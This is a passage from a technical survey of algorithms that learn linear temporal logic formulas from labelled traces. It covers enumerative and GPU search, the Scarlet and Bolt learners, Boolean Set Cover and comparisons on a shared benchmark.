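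The last point matters for Roy and Huang, whose learner chooses new traces to tell the remaining candidates apart, so it can't merge two formulas just because they agree on the traces so far. It discards a formula only when a rewriting rule makes it redundant on every trace. For example, it drops G φ ∧ G ψ because G(φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent and one node smaller. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* also uses such rules. They remove fewer formulas than merging on the traces would, and Roy and Huang's learner had to handle up to 5.1 million candidates, but enumeration was still faster than a SAT encoding at every target size they tested. The SAT version can use less memory on larger classes of formulas because it doesn't store the candidates one by one.

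Enumeration also adapts easily to mislabelled traces. The learner counts the errors in a formula's table and accepts the formula if there are few enough, rather than requiring it to match every label. Formulas with the same table make the same errors, so the learner still needs to keep only one formula per table.

### Why larger samples make the search harder

To check whether a formula separates the sample, the learner needs only the first bit of each row. Storing only these bits would save a lot of memory, but two formulas that agree on them can differ once they are used inside larger formulas. For example, a and X a are both true at the first position of aabaa, but putting X in front of each gives X a, which is true there, and XX a, which is false. The learner therefore has to compare whole tables, which grow with the total length of the traces.

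Formulas also share a table less often when the tables are larger. If we add the trace ab to aabaa, the learner can no longer merge FG a with F a, because F a is true at the first position of ab and FG a is false. Ten of the 26 formulas of size 3 now have new tables, up from five. An additional trace can split groups of equivalent formulas but cannot merge them. The same is true of adding letters at the beginning of a trace, because each bit depends only on the trace from its own position onward.

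At size 3, adding traces cannot raise the number above ten, because each of the other 16 formulas has the same meaning as an earlier one on every word over a and b. For example, FF a always means F a. Larger formulas can differ in many more ways, so more of them match only on the given traces and would be told apart by further ones. A single trace of five positions allows only 32 different tables, so the learner can never store more than 32 formulas for it. For 100 traces of ten positions, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful.

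Long samples therefore use up memory because they need larger tables and more of them. Bathie and colleagues found that full enumeration can't get much beyond formulas of size 8. Their learner stops enumerating there and combines the stored formulas using only ∧ and ∨.

### Running the search on a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple cores. It works best when many cores carry out the same instruction on different data, and slows down when they take different branches of a program or wait for data from distant parts of memory.

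Enumeration suits GPUs well. Each core can build and test a candidate using only the stored tables of the candidate's parts, so the GPU can work on many candidates of the same size at once. The rules for F and U also suit GPUs because every core performs the same shifts regardless of the bits, whereas a loop that stopped at the first b would take a different number of steps on each trace.

The learner of Valizadeh and colleagues stores each trace's row in one 64-bit integer and places the integers for up to 64 traces side by side, so a full table takes 512 bytes. This layout stores some bits twice. For example, the words anna and tina have eight positions but share the endings na and a, so six bits would be enough to record a formula's truth values on both. The learner keeps all eight because a shift only works if neighbouring positions of a trace have neighbouring bits. The fixed layout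 also limits trace length, and Bathie and colleagues could not run the learner on traces of 64 positions or more.

Whenever a core builds a table, the learner has to check whether it has already stored the same one. Valizadeh and colleagues describe this check as the most demanding part of the search. To save memory, their learner uses a hash function to turn each table of more than 126 bits into a 126-bit code, and compares the codes instead. Two different tables can have the same code, in which case the learner discards the second formula even though its table is new.

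The final output still separates the sample, because the learner tests each candidate before storing or discarding it. But it may not be a smallest formula, because the learner may have discarded a part that every smallest formula contains. For tables of up to 126 bits, the check is exact and the output is minimal. Only small samples fit within this limit, such as 12 traces of ten positions each.

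If the hash function spread its codes evenly, the chance that any two of a billion different tables had the same code would be about 6 in 10²¹. In tests on samples with a known minimal size, the learned formulas were only about 0.2% larger than necessary. But when Valizadeh and colleagues shortened the codes below about 70 bits, the learner abruptly began to run out of time or memory instead of finding slightly larger formulas, which they do not explain. Evenly spread 70-bit codes would still almost never collide among the tens of millions of tables that fit on the card, so the real codes are probably spread quite unevenly.

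### Splitting a sample that is too large

When a sample has too many traces for a single search, the learner divides it. In the simplest version, it splits the positive traces into P₁ and P₂ and the negative traces into N₁ and N₂. It then learns a formula φᵢⱼ for each of the four pairs, which is true on Pᵢ and false on Nⱼ, and outputs

(φ₁₁ ∧ φ₁₂) ∨ (φ₂₁ ∧ φ₂₂).

The first half is true on P₁ and false on all negative traces, and the second half does the same for P₂, so the whole formula separates the sample.

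The combined formula can be much larger than necessary. If F d separates the whole sample, all four searches may return F d, and the combination has size 11 instead of 2. The learner avoids this repetition by giving the later searches only the traces that the earlier formulas misclassified. The result can still be too large, because four formulas that each fit one part may have nothing in common with a short formula that fits all of them.

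If each search is exact, we can bound the size of the combined formula. Let k be the size of a smallest formula for the whole sample. This formula also separates each part, so none of the four formulas has more than k nodes, and the combination has at most 4k + 3. If the learner has to split the parts again, the bound rises to 16k + 15, and after s rounds of splitting it is 4ˢ(k + 1) − 1. For k = 5 and three rounds, that is 383 nodes. The formulas found in practice are usually far smaller, but the bound is almost useless for a sample with many thousands of traces.

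A second version draws a random subset small enough for one search and learns φ₁₁ from it. It then evaluates φ₁₁ on the whole sample and learns the other three formulas to correct its mistakes. For instance, φ₁₂ must separate the positive traces that φ₁₁ accepts from the negative traces that it wrongly accepts. If φ₁₁ makes no mistakes and the search on the subset was exact, φ₁₁ is a smallest formula for the whole sample, as with the decision trees of Neider and Gavran. This often works when the traces come from many runs of one system, since a few traces may already show the whole pattern.

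In either version, if the GPU runs out of memory during a search, the learner halves the number of traces it handles at once and tries again.

| Step | Does it keep the guarantee of a smallest formula? |
|---|---|
| Trying sizes in increasing order | yes |
| Computing tables with bitwise operations | yes |
| Building candidates of one size in parallel | yes |
| Keeping one formula per table | yes |
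| Comparing 126-bit codes instead of tables | only for tables of up to 126 bits |
| Splitting the sample | no |

Neider and Roy therefore classify the GPU learner as always outputting a separating formula, but not necessarily a smallest one. Enumeration can still produce smallest formulas, and they report that the enumerative learner of Ghiorzi and colleagues does so. Bathie and colleagues also ran a plain version of the search on an ordinary processor, and it either found a smallest formula or ran out of time.

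### What a faster machine can achieve

If each extra node multiplies the number of candidates by c, a machine that is a thousand times faster can search log(1000)/log(c) more nodes in the same time. In the earlier count of formulas over three letters, c was about 7 near size 10, which gives

log(1000)/log(7) ≈ 3.5.

Searching formulas with three more nodes takes 7³ = 343 times as much work, and four more nodes takes 7⁴ = 2,401 times. A search that used to finish formulas of size 10 can therefore now finish size 13, but not size 14. Even a machine a million times faster would extend the search by only seven nodes.

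Discarding formulas with the same table lowers c. If c fell to 4, the thousandfold speed-up would extend the search by five nodes instead of three and a half. Valizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the share of formulas with a new meaning approaches zero as formulas grow. That alone would not stop the exponential growth. If the number of formulas grows sevenfold with each node and the number of different meanings fourfold, the share of new meanings approaches zero even though their number quadruples with each node.

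Memory may run out before this extra speed is useful. Valizadeh and colleagues name the growth of the stored tables as the main limit on their learner. Their GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 31 million tables of 512 bytes, and adding cores doesn't make room for more tables.

Parallel hardware helps much more with large samples than with large formulas, because the time per candidate grows only in proportion to the size of the sample. A thousandfold speed-up lets a learner process a thousand times as many traces in the same time, if their tables fit in memory. The main claim of Valizadeh and colleagues is that their learner handles at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier ones. But it must split the sample to do this, so at that scale it can no longer guarantee a smallest formula.

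## Learners that give up the guarantee of a smallest formula

Scarlet and Bolt, two learners that run on ordinary processors, give up the guarantee of a smallest formula by design to reach larger formulas. Both systematically generate many small temporal formulas, then use a faster but incomplete method to join some of them with ∧ and ∨. They differ mainly in which small formulas they start from. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026), which deals with formulas with time limits, uses a tool such as Bolt or Scarlet for the untimed part of its search.

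### Scarlet's directed formulas

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, introduce Scarlet with a robot that collects office waste and empties it into a container. At each moment the robot is in the office (o), in the hallway (h), at the container (c) or in a wet area (w). One run is positive and three are negative:

- positive: u = hhhhohch
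- negative: v₁ = hhhhhchohh, v₂ = hhhhhowchhh and v₃ = hhhhhwowcww.

The robot should visit the office and then the container, and never enter the wet area. As a formula, this is

F(o ∧ FX c) ∧ G¬w.

Raha and colleagues call the left part a directed formula. It lists observations in the order they must occur, with a gap before each one. The gap Xⁿ means "exactly n positions later", and FXⁿ means "at least n positions later". Each observation is a conjunction of propositions and negated propositions. For example, F(p ∧ q ∧ FXX ¬p) means that p and q both hold at some position and p is false at least two positions later.

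The chains in the hardness proof for LTL(F, ∧) were simple directed formulas, with a single letter in each observation. F p ∧ F q isn't directed, because it doesn't specify the order of p and q.

### Building formulas along the traces

A bottom-up enumerator builds F(o ∧ FX c) from the inside. It starts with c and stores a bit for every position, since the larger formula may depend on any of them. Scarlet starts from the outside, with F o, and stores for each trace only the positions where the last observation can match.

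| Formula | u | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F o | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| F(o ∧ FX c) | 7 | none | 8 | 9 |
| F w | none | none | 7 | 6, 8, 10, 11 |

To extend F o, Scarlet looks up in a precomputed index which observations occur after the stored positions. In u, a c occurs at position 7, two places after the o, so Scarlet can add c with an exact gap, which gives F(o ∧ XX c), or with a looser one, which gives F(o ∧ FX c). In v₁, the only c comes before the o, so the list of positions is empty for both formulas, and both are false on v₁.

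Scarlet takes each extension from the traces, so it doesn't spend time on patterns that never occur in them. A bottom-up enumerator has to build formulas for those patterns before it can discard them.

Scarlet measures a directed formula by its length (the number of observations) and its width (the largest number of propositions in any observation). It generates formulas in order of length plus width, starting with length 1 and width 1, then length 2 and width 1, then length 1 and width 2, and so on. To increase the width, it takes two formulas with the same gaps and merges them observation by observation. For example, X(a ∧ X b) and X(b ∧ X c) become X((a ∧ b) ∧ X(b ∧ c)).

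To merge two formulas, the published pseudocode intersects their lists of positions. This is correct for exact gaps but can fail for looser ones. On the trace {a}; {b}; {c}, both F(a ∧ FX c) and F(b ∧ FX c) have the list {3}, so the pseudocode also gives {3} to the merged formula F((a ∧ b) ∧ FX c), although a and b never hold together. Evaluating the finished formula on the sample catches such errors and takes little computation.

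Directed formulas contain no G. To get formulas with G, Scarlet swaps the positive and negative traces, runs the same search, and negates the result. After the swap, F w is true on two of the three runs that now count as positive, and it is false on u. Its negation is G¬w.

### Combining directed formulas

In the table, F(o ∧ FX c) is false on v₁, and G¬w is false on v₂ and v₃. Both are true on u, so their conjunction separates the sample. To find such combinations among thousands of directed formulas, Scarlet can use a standard decision-tree learner or a greedy method that Raha and colleagues designed.

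The greedy method scores each formula by dividing the number of traces it classifies correctly by a term that grows roughly like the square root of its size. A formula four times as large as another must classify somewhat less than twice as many traces correctly to get the same score. Raha and colleagues chose the square root by experiment, so that size would matter less than accuracy. The method repeatedly takes the five highest-scoring formulas and tries to improve them by joining them to others with ∧ or ∨.

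A longer version of the paper, *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Formulas in Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), shows that combinations of directed formulas can express everything in LTL(F, X, ∧, ∨). The main step is to list the possible orders of events. F p ∧ F q is equivalent to

F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p).

This matters when the two events are inside another F. The formula F(r ∧ F p ∧ F q) has size 8 and isn't directed. Listing both orders gives two directed formulas of size 8, and their combination has size 17. With five events after r, the original formula has size 17, but there are 120 orders, and the combination has size 2,159. So a formula can be equivalent to one in Scarlet's fragment that is far too large to find in practice.

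### What an anytime learner guarantees

An anytime learner outputs a separating formula as soon as it finds one, then looks for a smaller one until it finishes or we stop it. Scarlet stores the smallest formula it has found and then tries only smaller candidates.

The learner has to continue after finding its first solution because it doesn't generate formulas in order of size. X²⁰ p can appear in the first batch because it has only one observation, even though its size is 21. F(p ∧ F q) has size 5 but comes later because it has two observations.

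In the robot example, the first batch contains XXXX o, which means the robot is in the office at the fifth position. This formula has size 5, and it is true on u and false on the three negative runs. The intended formula has size 10, so Scarlet would never output it on this sample. An exact learner wouldn't output it either, so the fault is in the sample rather than the algorithm.

Bathie and colleagues state that Scarlet's last formula is minimal within its fragment if the search runs to the end. Raha and colleagues claim only that the output always separates the sample, and say it may not be the smallest formula that does. Neider and Roy, two of Scarlet's four authors, also say only that it produces separating formulas.

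The weaker claim fits the algorithm better. A completed search can rule out every smaller directed formula, but the greedy method tries only some combinations and can miss a smaller one. According to the longer version of the paper, Scarlet is guaranteed to find a separating combination only if the method can work with any number of formulas instead of the best five, and even then the combination may not be minimal.

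According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet usually keeps running long after it has found its last formula. If we stop it early, we may have a separating formula, but we don't know how much smaller another one could be. If we stop a SAT learner early, we have a lower bound on the size of a separating formula but no formula.

### A property outside Scarlet's fragment

Scarlet doesn't use U and never puts F inside G, so it cannot express G(a → F b). If a is a request and b an answer, this formula means that an answer eventually follows every request.

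We can see why by comparing the word (ab)ⁿ, which repeats ab n times, with the word (ab)ⁿa. The first satisfies G(a → F b), but the second doesn't, because no b follows its last a. If a directed formula is true on (ab)ⁿa, we can move each part of its match to the left in steps of two letters, since the word repeats every two letters, until the match lies near the beginning. If n is large enough, the match then doesn't use the final a, so the formula is also true on (ab)ⁿ. Conversely, adding a letter at the end never makes a directed formula false. Every directed formula therefore has the same truth value on both words once n is large enough, and so does every combination of directed formulas with ¬, ∧ and ∨.

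Scarlet can still separate a sample labeled by this property, because traces of limited length also differ in other ways, such as which letter is at position 7. But its formula will be wrong on some longer traces.

### Bolt and the first bit of each row

Bolt, a learner by Bathie and colleagues, doesn't restrict the temporal operators. It enumerates all formulas up to size 8, storing one formula per characteristic table, and outputs the first that separates the sample. If none does, it combines the stored formulas using only ∧ and ∨.

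This means Bolt needs only the first bit of each row for the rest of the search, because only temporal operators refer to later positions. For 100 traces of 64 positions, each formula then takes 100 bits instead of 6,400.

Many formulas with different tables have the same first bits, and Bolt keeps only the smallest formula in each such group. On 780 randomly chosen tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average, with the factor ranging from 1.09 to 48.

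### Boolean Set Cover

The remaining task, Boolean Set Cover, is to combine formulas from a given list with ∧ and ∨ into a separating formula of least total weight. Each formula in the list has a weight, and we know which traces it accepts. In Bolt, a formula's weight is its size, and each ∧ or ∨ adds 1.

Suppose we have three positive and three negative words, and only the formulas XX a, F b and F c, with weights 3, 2 and 2.

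| Word | Label | XX a | F b | F c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba | positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| acb | positive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| aca | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| abb | negative | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| acc | negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aa | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XX a is false on all the negative words, but it also misses acb. F b and F c both accept acb, but each also accepts a negative word. These two errors are on different words, so F b ∧ F c is true on acb and false on all three negative words. The combination

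XX a ∨ (F b ∧ F c)

therefore separates the sample, and its weight is 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9.

No lighter combination exists, because each of the three formulas is necessary. Without XX a, the words aba and abb have identical rows. Without F b, the only formula that accepts acb is F c, which also accepts acc. Without F c, the words acb and abb have identical rows. The three formulas have a total weight of 7, and joining them takes at least two connectives.

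### Testing whether a combination exists

By the same reasoning, Bathie and colleagues prove the general result that a separating combination exists exactly when, for every positive trace p and every negative trace n, some formula on the list accepts p and rejects n.

If this condition holds, we can write down a solution. For each positive trace, join all the formulas that accept it with ∧. The result accepts that trace, and it rejects every negative trace because at least one of its parts does. Then join these results with ∨. In the example, this gives

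(XX a ∧ F b) ∨ (F b ∧ F c) ∨ (XX a ∧ F c),

which separates the sample but has weight 19.

If the condition fails, there is a pair p and n such that every formula that accepts p also accepts n. Combining formulas with ∧ and ∨ can't change this. If φ ∧ ψ accepts p, then φ and ψ both accept p, so both accept n, and so does φ ∧ ψ. If φ ∨ ψ accepts p, then φ or ψ accepts p and therefore n, so φ ∨ ψ accepts n. The same argument applies to larger combinations, so none of them separates p from n.

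The test takes polynomial time, but finding the lightest combination is NP-hard. If there are no negative traces, ∧ is useless, because dropping one side of it still accepts the same positive traces. If all weights are also equal, the task is to accept every positive trace with as few formulas as possible, which is the set cover problem from the hardness proofs. The problem is also in NP, since the solution from the test shows that a polynomial-size combination exists whenever any does. Bolt's remaining problem is therefore still hard, but it has no temporal operators, and fast approximate methods work well on it.

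### Discarding dominated formulas

One formula dominates another if it has at most the same weight and correctly classifies every trace that the other classifies correctly. In the example, F b dominates XX b. F b has weight 2, while XX b has weight 3. XX b correctly classifies only acb, acc and aa, and F b correctly classifies all three as well as aba.

We can discard a dominated formula without losing the optimal solution, because the dominating formula can replace it in any combination. On a positive trace, the replacement can only change a part from false to true, which cannot make a true combination false if it uses only ∧ and ∨. On a negative trace, the reverse holds. The new combination therefore classifies at least as many traces correctly and is no heavier. The argument fails if the combination contains negation, because a part that becomes correct could then make the whole wrong.

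Comparing every formula with every other takes about a trillion comparisons for a million formulas, and Bathie and colleagues argue that a substantially faster exact method is unlikely to exist. Bolt therefore compares each formula only with a few of the most accurate ones of the same or lower weight. Using three per weight reduced the number of formulas by a further factor of 3.45 on average, and using 50 reduced it by a factor of 6.6. Bolt misses some dominated formulas this way, which only makes it slower.

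### Beam search

Bolt then builds combinations in order of weight, but for each weight it keeps only the 100 that classify the most traces correctly, a technique called beam search. This leaves at most about 47 million combinations to test up to weight 70, even counting both orders of each pair.

The limit also applies to the enumerated formulas. These have weights from 1 to 8, so the beam search starts from at most 800 of them, even if the enumeration produced more.

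A formula that looks unpromising by itself may be essential to the solution. In the example, suppose Bolt kept only one formula for each weight. F b and F c both have weight 2, and each classifies four of the six words correctly. Bolt would keep whichever came first and discard the other. By the existence test, no combination of the remaining two formulas separates the sample. If Bolt keeps two formulas for each weight, it finds the solution at weight 9.

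If the search reaches weight 70 without success, Bolt splits the sample much as the GPU learner does, halving the larger of P and N each time. Here splitting also makes the method complete, meaning that Bolt always finds a separating combination if its list allows one and it has enough time. In the worst case, the splitting continues until one positive and one negative trace remain, and Bolt picks the lightest formula on the list that separates them. Such a formula exists, by the existence test, if the original problem has a solution. The resulting combination can be very large. With 100 positive and 100 negative traces, complete splitting produces 10,000 pairs and a formula with up to 89,999 nodes.

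### What the combinations leave out

Unlike Scarlet, Bolt provides a bound on how much larger its output can be than the smallest formula. If Bolt finds a formula during the enumeration, that formula is minimal. If it has to combine formulas, no formula of size 8 or less separates the sample. When Bolt returns a combination of size 13, for example, the smallest formula has size at least 9, so the output is at most about 44% larger than the smallest formula.

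The combinations can't put a temporal operator around a large formula. The earlier formula for the robot that delivers what it picks up shows how soon this matters. With → written out in terms of ¬ and ∨, which are the operators that Bathie and colleagues list, it becomes

G(¬pickup ∨ X(¬pickup U deliver)).

This formula has nine nodes, one more than Bolt enumerates. Its outermost operator is G, so Bolt can't build it with ∧ and ∨ either. We could raise the limit to 9, but Bathie and colleagues found that higher limits lead to more timeouts, while lower ones lead to much larger formulas.

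In other cases, Bolt can express the same property with a larger formula. X⁵(p ∧ (q ∨ r)) has size 10, but Bolt would have to move the X's inwards, for instance to

X⁵ p ∧ X⁵(q ∨ r),

which has size 15.

For some samples, Bolt can't find a separating formula even though one exists. Suppose the only positive word consists of 21 a's and the only negative word of 20. The formula X²⁰ a, of size 21, separates them because it requires a 21st position. On words that contain only a's, the truth of a formula depends only on the number of remaining positions, and a formula with d copies of X can't distinguish between two numbers greater than d. A formula of size 8 contains at most seven X's, so every formula on Bolt's list has the same truth value on both words. By the existence test, no combination of these formulas separates the two words.

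This sample is trivial for Scarlet because X²⁰ a is a directed formula with a single observation. The request-and-answer property G(¬a ∨ F b) is outside Scarlet's fragment, but Bolt's enumeration includes it because it has only six nodes.

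## How large a problem current learners solve

Early tests used short traces, such as Neider and Gavran's ten-position ones, and the formulas found were mostly short. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, generated 256 samples from eight common specification patterns. Each sample had 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 positions. They compared Scarlet with Neider and Gavran's SAT learner and with a version of SySLite they had adapted to future operators. They switched off U in the other two learners, since Scarlet doesn't use it, and gave each run 900 seconds on one processor core. They also ran all three on 98 older samples.

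| Learner | Timeouts on 256 new samples | Timeouts on 98 older samples |
|---|---|---|
| SAT learner | 85 | 15 |
| Adapted SySLite | 36 | 6 |
| Scarlet | 13 | 3 |

All three learners finished on 170 of the new samples, and they returned only formulas of size 7 or less. Scarlet's formula was the same size as those of the two exact learners on 150 of these samples and larger on 20. The average size was 3.21 for Scarlet and 3.07 for the exact learners, so giving up the guarantee of minimality made little difference to formula size, at least on problems this small.

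Raha and colleagues tested Scarlet's limits with two formulas of size 8 from robot motion planning. The first, F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ F a₃, means that the robot visits three regions in any order. The second, F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ F a₃)), means that it visits them in the order a₁, a₂, a₃. With traces of ten positions, Scarlet handled 50,000 traces for the first formula but failed at 6,000 or more for the second. Its running time grew almost linearly with the number of traces, quadratically with their length, and almost exponentially with the size of the formula.

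Scarlet often found its final formula long before it stopped. For five regions in any order, it found the original size-14 formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then searched for a smaller one until time ran out. On the 243 new samples where it finished, it took 10.8 seconds on average to find its final formula and 25.2 seconds to stop.

### Exhaustive search and the GPU

Exact learners also became faster. Ghiorzi and colleagues' exhaustive search was about 100,000 times faster than the SAT learner on two of the sample sets that Gaglione and colleagues used. Only a factor of about ten came from their optimisations. The patterns behind these samples are short, so an enumerator has few formulas to try, while a SAT learner must still generate clauses for every position of every trace.

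They then applied the search to a robot that had to carry an object to a kitchen before its battery ran out. Twelve Boolean variables recorded the robot's location, its battery level and whether it was holding the object. On a laptop, the hardest of the searches that finished took about 32 seconds and returned a formula with nine nodes. But when the traces had one position for every log message, they stopped the search after 16 hours without a result. They solved this by merging consecutive identical positions, which shortened the data by a factor of up to 86. After merging, X refers to the next change in the recorded facts rather than the next moment.

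Ghiorzi and colleagues also tried a GPU and saw no improvement. They suspected that evaluating a formula involves too many loops and branches for such hardware. A year later, Valizadeh and colleagues removed the branches and reported that their GPU learner handled far more traces than existing learners and was on average at least 46 times faster. They also wrote that industry would need learners to handle traces that are commonly millions of characters long, and that there can be millions of these traces.

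### A common set of 15,595 tasks

These tests used different samples, machines and time limits, so we can't rank the learners by comparing the published times. Bathie and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark of 15,595 tasks in ten families, which draw on all the public benchmarks they knew of. The traces have 16, 32 or 64 positions, and a task typically has 5, 20 or 100 traces in each class. Each learner had 60 seconds per task.

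| Family | Source of the traces | Tasks | Bolt solved | Scarlet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | common specification patterns | 81 | 81 | 74 |
| Ordered Sequence | a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,188 |
| Subword | F(a₀ ∧ XF(a₁ ∧ …)) | 1,256 | 1,182 | 532 |
| Subset | F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … | 1,800 | 1,082 | 1,304 |
| Hamming | one positive trace, and altered copies as negatives | 500 | 304 | 3 |
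| Single counter | a counter that goes up in steps | 46 | 22 | 17 |
| Double counter | two such counters | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Nim | the game of Nim | 63 | 22 | 23 |
| Random conjuncts | formulas joined with ∧ | 8,172 | 8,074 | 7,549 |
| Random Boolean combinations | patterns of F and X, joined at random | 1,499 | 1,440 | 771 |
| All | | 15,595 | 14,374 | 11,468 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet 74%. Random conjuncts, which make up more than half of the suite, raise both totals because the learners solve nearly all of them. On the other 7,423 tasks, Bolt solved 85% and Scarlet 53%.

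Bolt solved 2,906 more tasks than Scarlet in total. Bathie and colleagues give this figure as the number of tasks on which Bolt returned a formula and Scarlet did not, but that number is higher, because Scarlet solved more tasks than Bolt in two families. The counts in the table imply that Bolt alone solved at least 3,129 tasks and Scarlet alone solved at least 223.

Bolt was also more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger on 98%. The timing rule favoured Scarlet, since it counted only the time until Scarlet's last formula, not the time until it stopped. But Bolt is written in Rust and Scarlet in Python, which is usually much slower, so the ratio doesn't measure the algorithms alone. Bathie and colleagues also chose Bolt's settings using 20% of the data.

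### Why the families differ

Scarlet does not support the until operator U, so it can't express the formulas behind the Ordered Sequence tasks and must separate the traces with other formulas. It solved 55% of the tasks, with formulas on average 1.70 times as large as the shortest known. Bolt solved all of them in an average of 0.28 seconds. The formula for a sequence of four letters needs only seven nodes, a size that Bolt searches exhaustively.

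Bathie and colleagues suggest that Scarlet does better on Subset because the source formulas belong to the class it searches. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Subword formulas also belong to that class, and Bolt solved more than twice as many Subword tasks as Scarlet.

Scarlet's search order explains the difference better. Each part of F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ F a₂ is a directed formula with one observation, so Scarlet generates all the parts in its first batch and only has to join them. A five-letter subword is a single directed formula with five observations, which Scarlet reaches much later. The tests with regions in any order and in a fixed order showed the same pattern. Bolt can also join the parts of a Subset formula, but only after enumerating everything up to size 8, which takes longer with more propositions.

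The Hamming tasks are the closest to the samples in the hardness proofs. As in the reduction from set cover, each task has a single positive trace and negative traces that differ from it at a few positions. A formula must be true on the positive trace and false on every negative one, despite these small differences. Scarlet solved three of the 500 tasks, in 43 seconds on average.

The counter and Nim families come from a competition for programs that construct systems from specifications. Neither learner solved half of the tasks in any of these three families. The families contain only 127 tasks in total, so they hardly affect the overall score.

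### Comparison with the GPU learner

The GPU learner can't process traces of 64 positions, so it can be compared with Bolt only on the remaining 11,038 tasks. It solved 10,948 of them (99%), and Bolt solved 10,259 (93%). Subtracting Bolt's results here from its results on the full suite gives its results on the longest traces.

| Family | Under 64 positions: tasks | GPU learner | Bolt | 64 positions: tasks | Bolt |
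|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | 1,200 | 1,174 | 710 | 600 | 372 |
| Hamming | 320 | 308 | 284 | 180 | 20 |
| The other eight | 9,518 | 9,466 | 9,265 | 3,777 | 3,723 |
| All | 11,038 | 10,948 | 10,259 | 4,557 | 4,115 |

Most of the GPU learner's lead comes from Subset. It also solved 62 of the 85 counter and Nim tasks, while Bolt solved 35.

Longer traces made little difference to Bolt except in the Hamming family, where its success rate fell from 89% to 11%. A likely reason is that a formula of size 8 can use X to reach no further than the eighth position. If the altered letter comes later, Bolt needs a short formula with F, G or U that happens to distinguish the traces, and such formulas are probably rarer for long traces.

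The average times on solved tasks were almost equal, at 2.48 seconds for the GPU learner and 2.56 for Bolt, but they are hard to interpret because the GPU learner runs thousands of operations at once, while Bolt uses no parallel hardware. The GPU learner also needs about 0.75 seconds to start, longer than Bolt takes for many easy tasks. Bathie and colleagues advise against comparing the formula sizes, because the GPU learner has fewer operators to build formulas from.

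Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without its combination step, Boolean Set Cover, so that it kept enumerating larger formulas instead. This version solved fewer of the hard tasks. With Boolean Set Cover, Bolt's formulas were only slightly larger than the minimal ones that plain enumeration finds.

### What counts as a solved task

A learner solves a task if it returns, within 60 seconds, any formula that separates the traces. The formula doesn't have to be minimal or resemble the formula that generated the traces.

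Bathie and colleagues divide the size of each formula by that of the shortest one that Scarlet, Bolt or the GPU learner found for the same task in any run. Bolt's average ratio was 1.01 and Scarlet's 1.15. If the three learners return formulas of size 18, 20 and 22, but a formula of size 12 exists that none of them found, the first learner gets a perfect ratio of 1.00 even though its formula is 50% larger than necessary. The ratio is most reliable on easy tasks, where Bolt's exhaustive phase proves the minimum size.

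The averages are also geometric means, so rare failures have little effect on them. If a learner returns the shortest known formula on 99 tasks and one ten times too large on the hundredth, its geometric mean is 1.02, while the ordinary mean would be 1.09. Each learner's average covers only the tasks it solved, so the hardest tasks may count toward one learner's average but not another's.

Apart from the Hamming tasks, the traces come from known formulas. For most families, a program turns the formula into an automaton and draws random runs that the automaton accepts or rejects. A short separating formula often exists for such traces, which isn't guaranteed for recordings of a real system. Raha and colleagues note that an older method, which draws traces at random and then labels them, often produces samples that a formula much smaller than the source can separate. Results on those samples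 therefore overstate the size of the formulas a learner can handle.

With few traces, a learner can also succeed by luck. A formula that is true on each trace with probability one half, independently of the label, separates five positive from five negative traces with probability 1/1,024, so about ten of 10,000 such formulas would do so. With 100 traces per class, this is practically impossible, but the learner may still return a formula that differs from the source on kinds of traces missing from the sample. Ten Cate and colleagues showed that singling out a formula requires particular traces, which a random sample may not contain.

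In the practical example of the robot that had to reach the kitchen, Ghiorzi and colleagues wanted an explanation that involved the battery, but the smallest formula meant only that the robot eventually reaches the area around its destination. This formula solved the task as stated, separating the successful runs from the failures perfectly, because a robot that runs out of power never arrives. However, it was of little use for finding out why the robot failed. To get a formula that included the battery, they had to prevent the learner from using two of the position variables.

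A benchmark could test this directly by checking each learned formula on new traces or comparing it with the source. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* compares learned formulas with the source, but the 2025 benchmark reports only time, size and the number of solved tasks.

### Newer learners

No newer learner appears to have published results on the 15,595 tasks as of October 2026. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, from August 2026, still names Scarlet and Bolt as the tools for finite traces. Other work from 2026 changes the problem, for example by allowing uncertain traces or by letting the learner ask questions, as Roy and Huang do. Running times from that work aren't comparable with Bolt's.

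### How far learners have proved minimality

In slides from July 2024, Valizadeh and colleagues wrote that enumeration solves minimal learning "in-the-small, but scaling is unsolved". The published results suggest that "small" means formulas of about seven or eight nodes for samples with hundreds of traces, and perhaps a dozen nodes in favourable cases.

The SAT learner finished on 171 of the 256 test samples, and at least 170 of the formulas it found had size 7 or less. Raha and colleagues describe formulas of size 8 as computationally challenging for both exact learners. Bolt proves minimality only up to size 8, where its exhaustive phase ends. Ghiorzi and colleagues find larger formulas on smaller samples, but report that their search usually runs out of memory above size 12 to 14, depending on the number of propositions.

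Results for larger targets don't necessarily show that an exact learner can prove minimality at that size, because the smallest formula that fits the traces may be much smaller than the target. In tests by Luo and colleagues, for example, Camacho and McIlraith's exact learner solved a few targets with 15 operators, but the formulas it found may have been much smaller.

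## Temporal formulas inferred from human demonstrations

Someone who teaches a robot to set a table by demonstration usually shows it how to do the task correctly. They rarely demonstrate mistakes, and for some tasks doing so would be dangerous. The learner therefore often has positive traces but no negative ones. The learning problem then has a useless solution, since the formula "true" fits any set of demonstrations and no formula is smaller.

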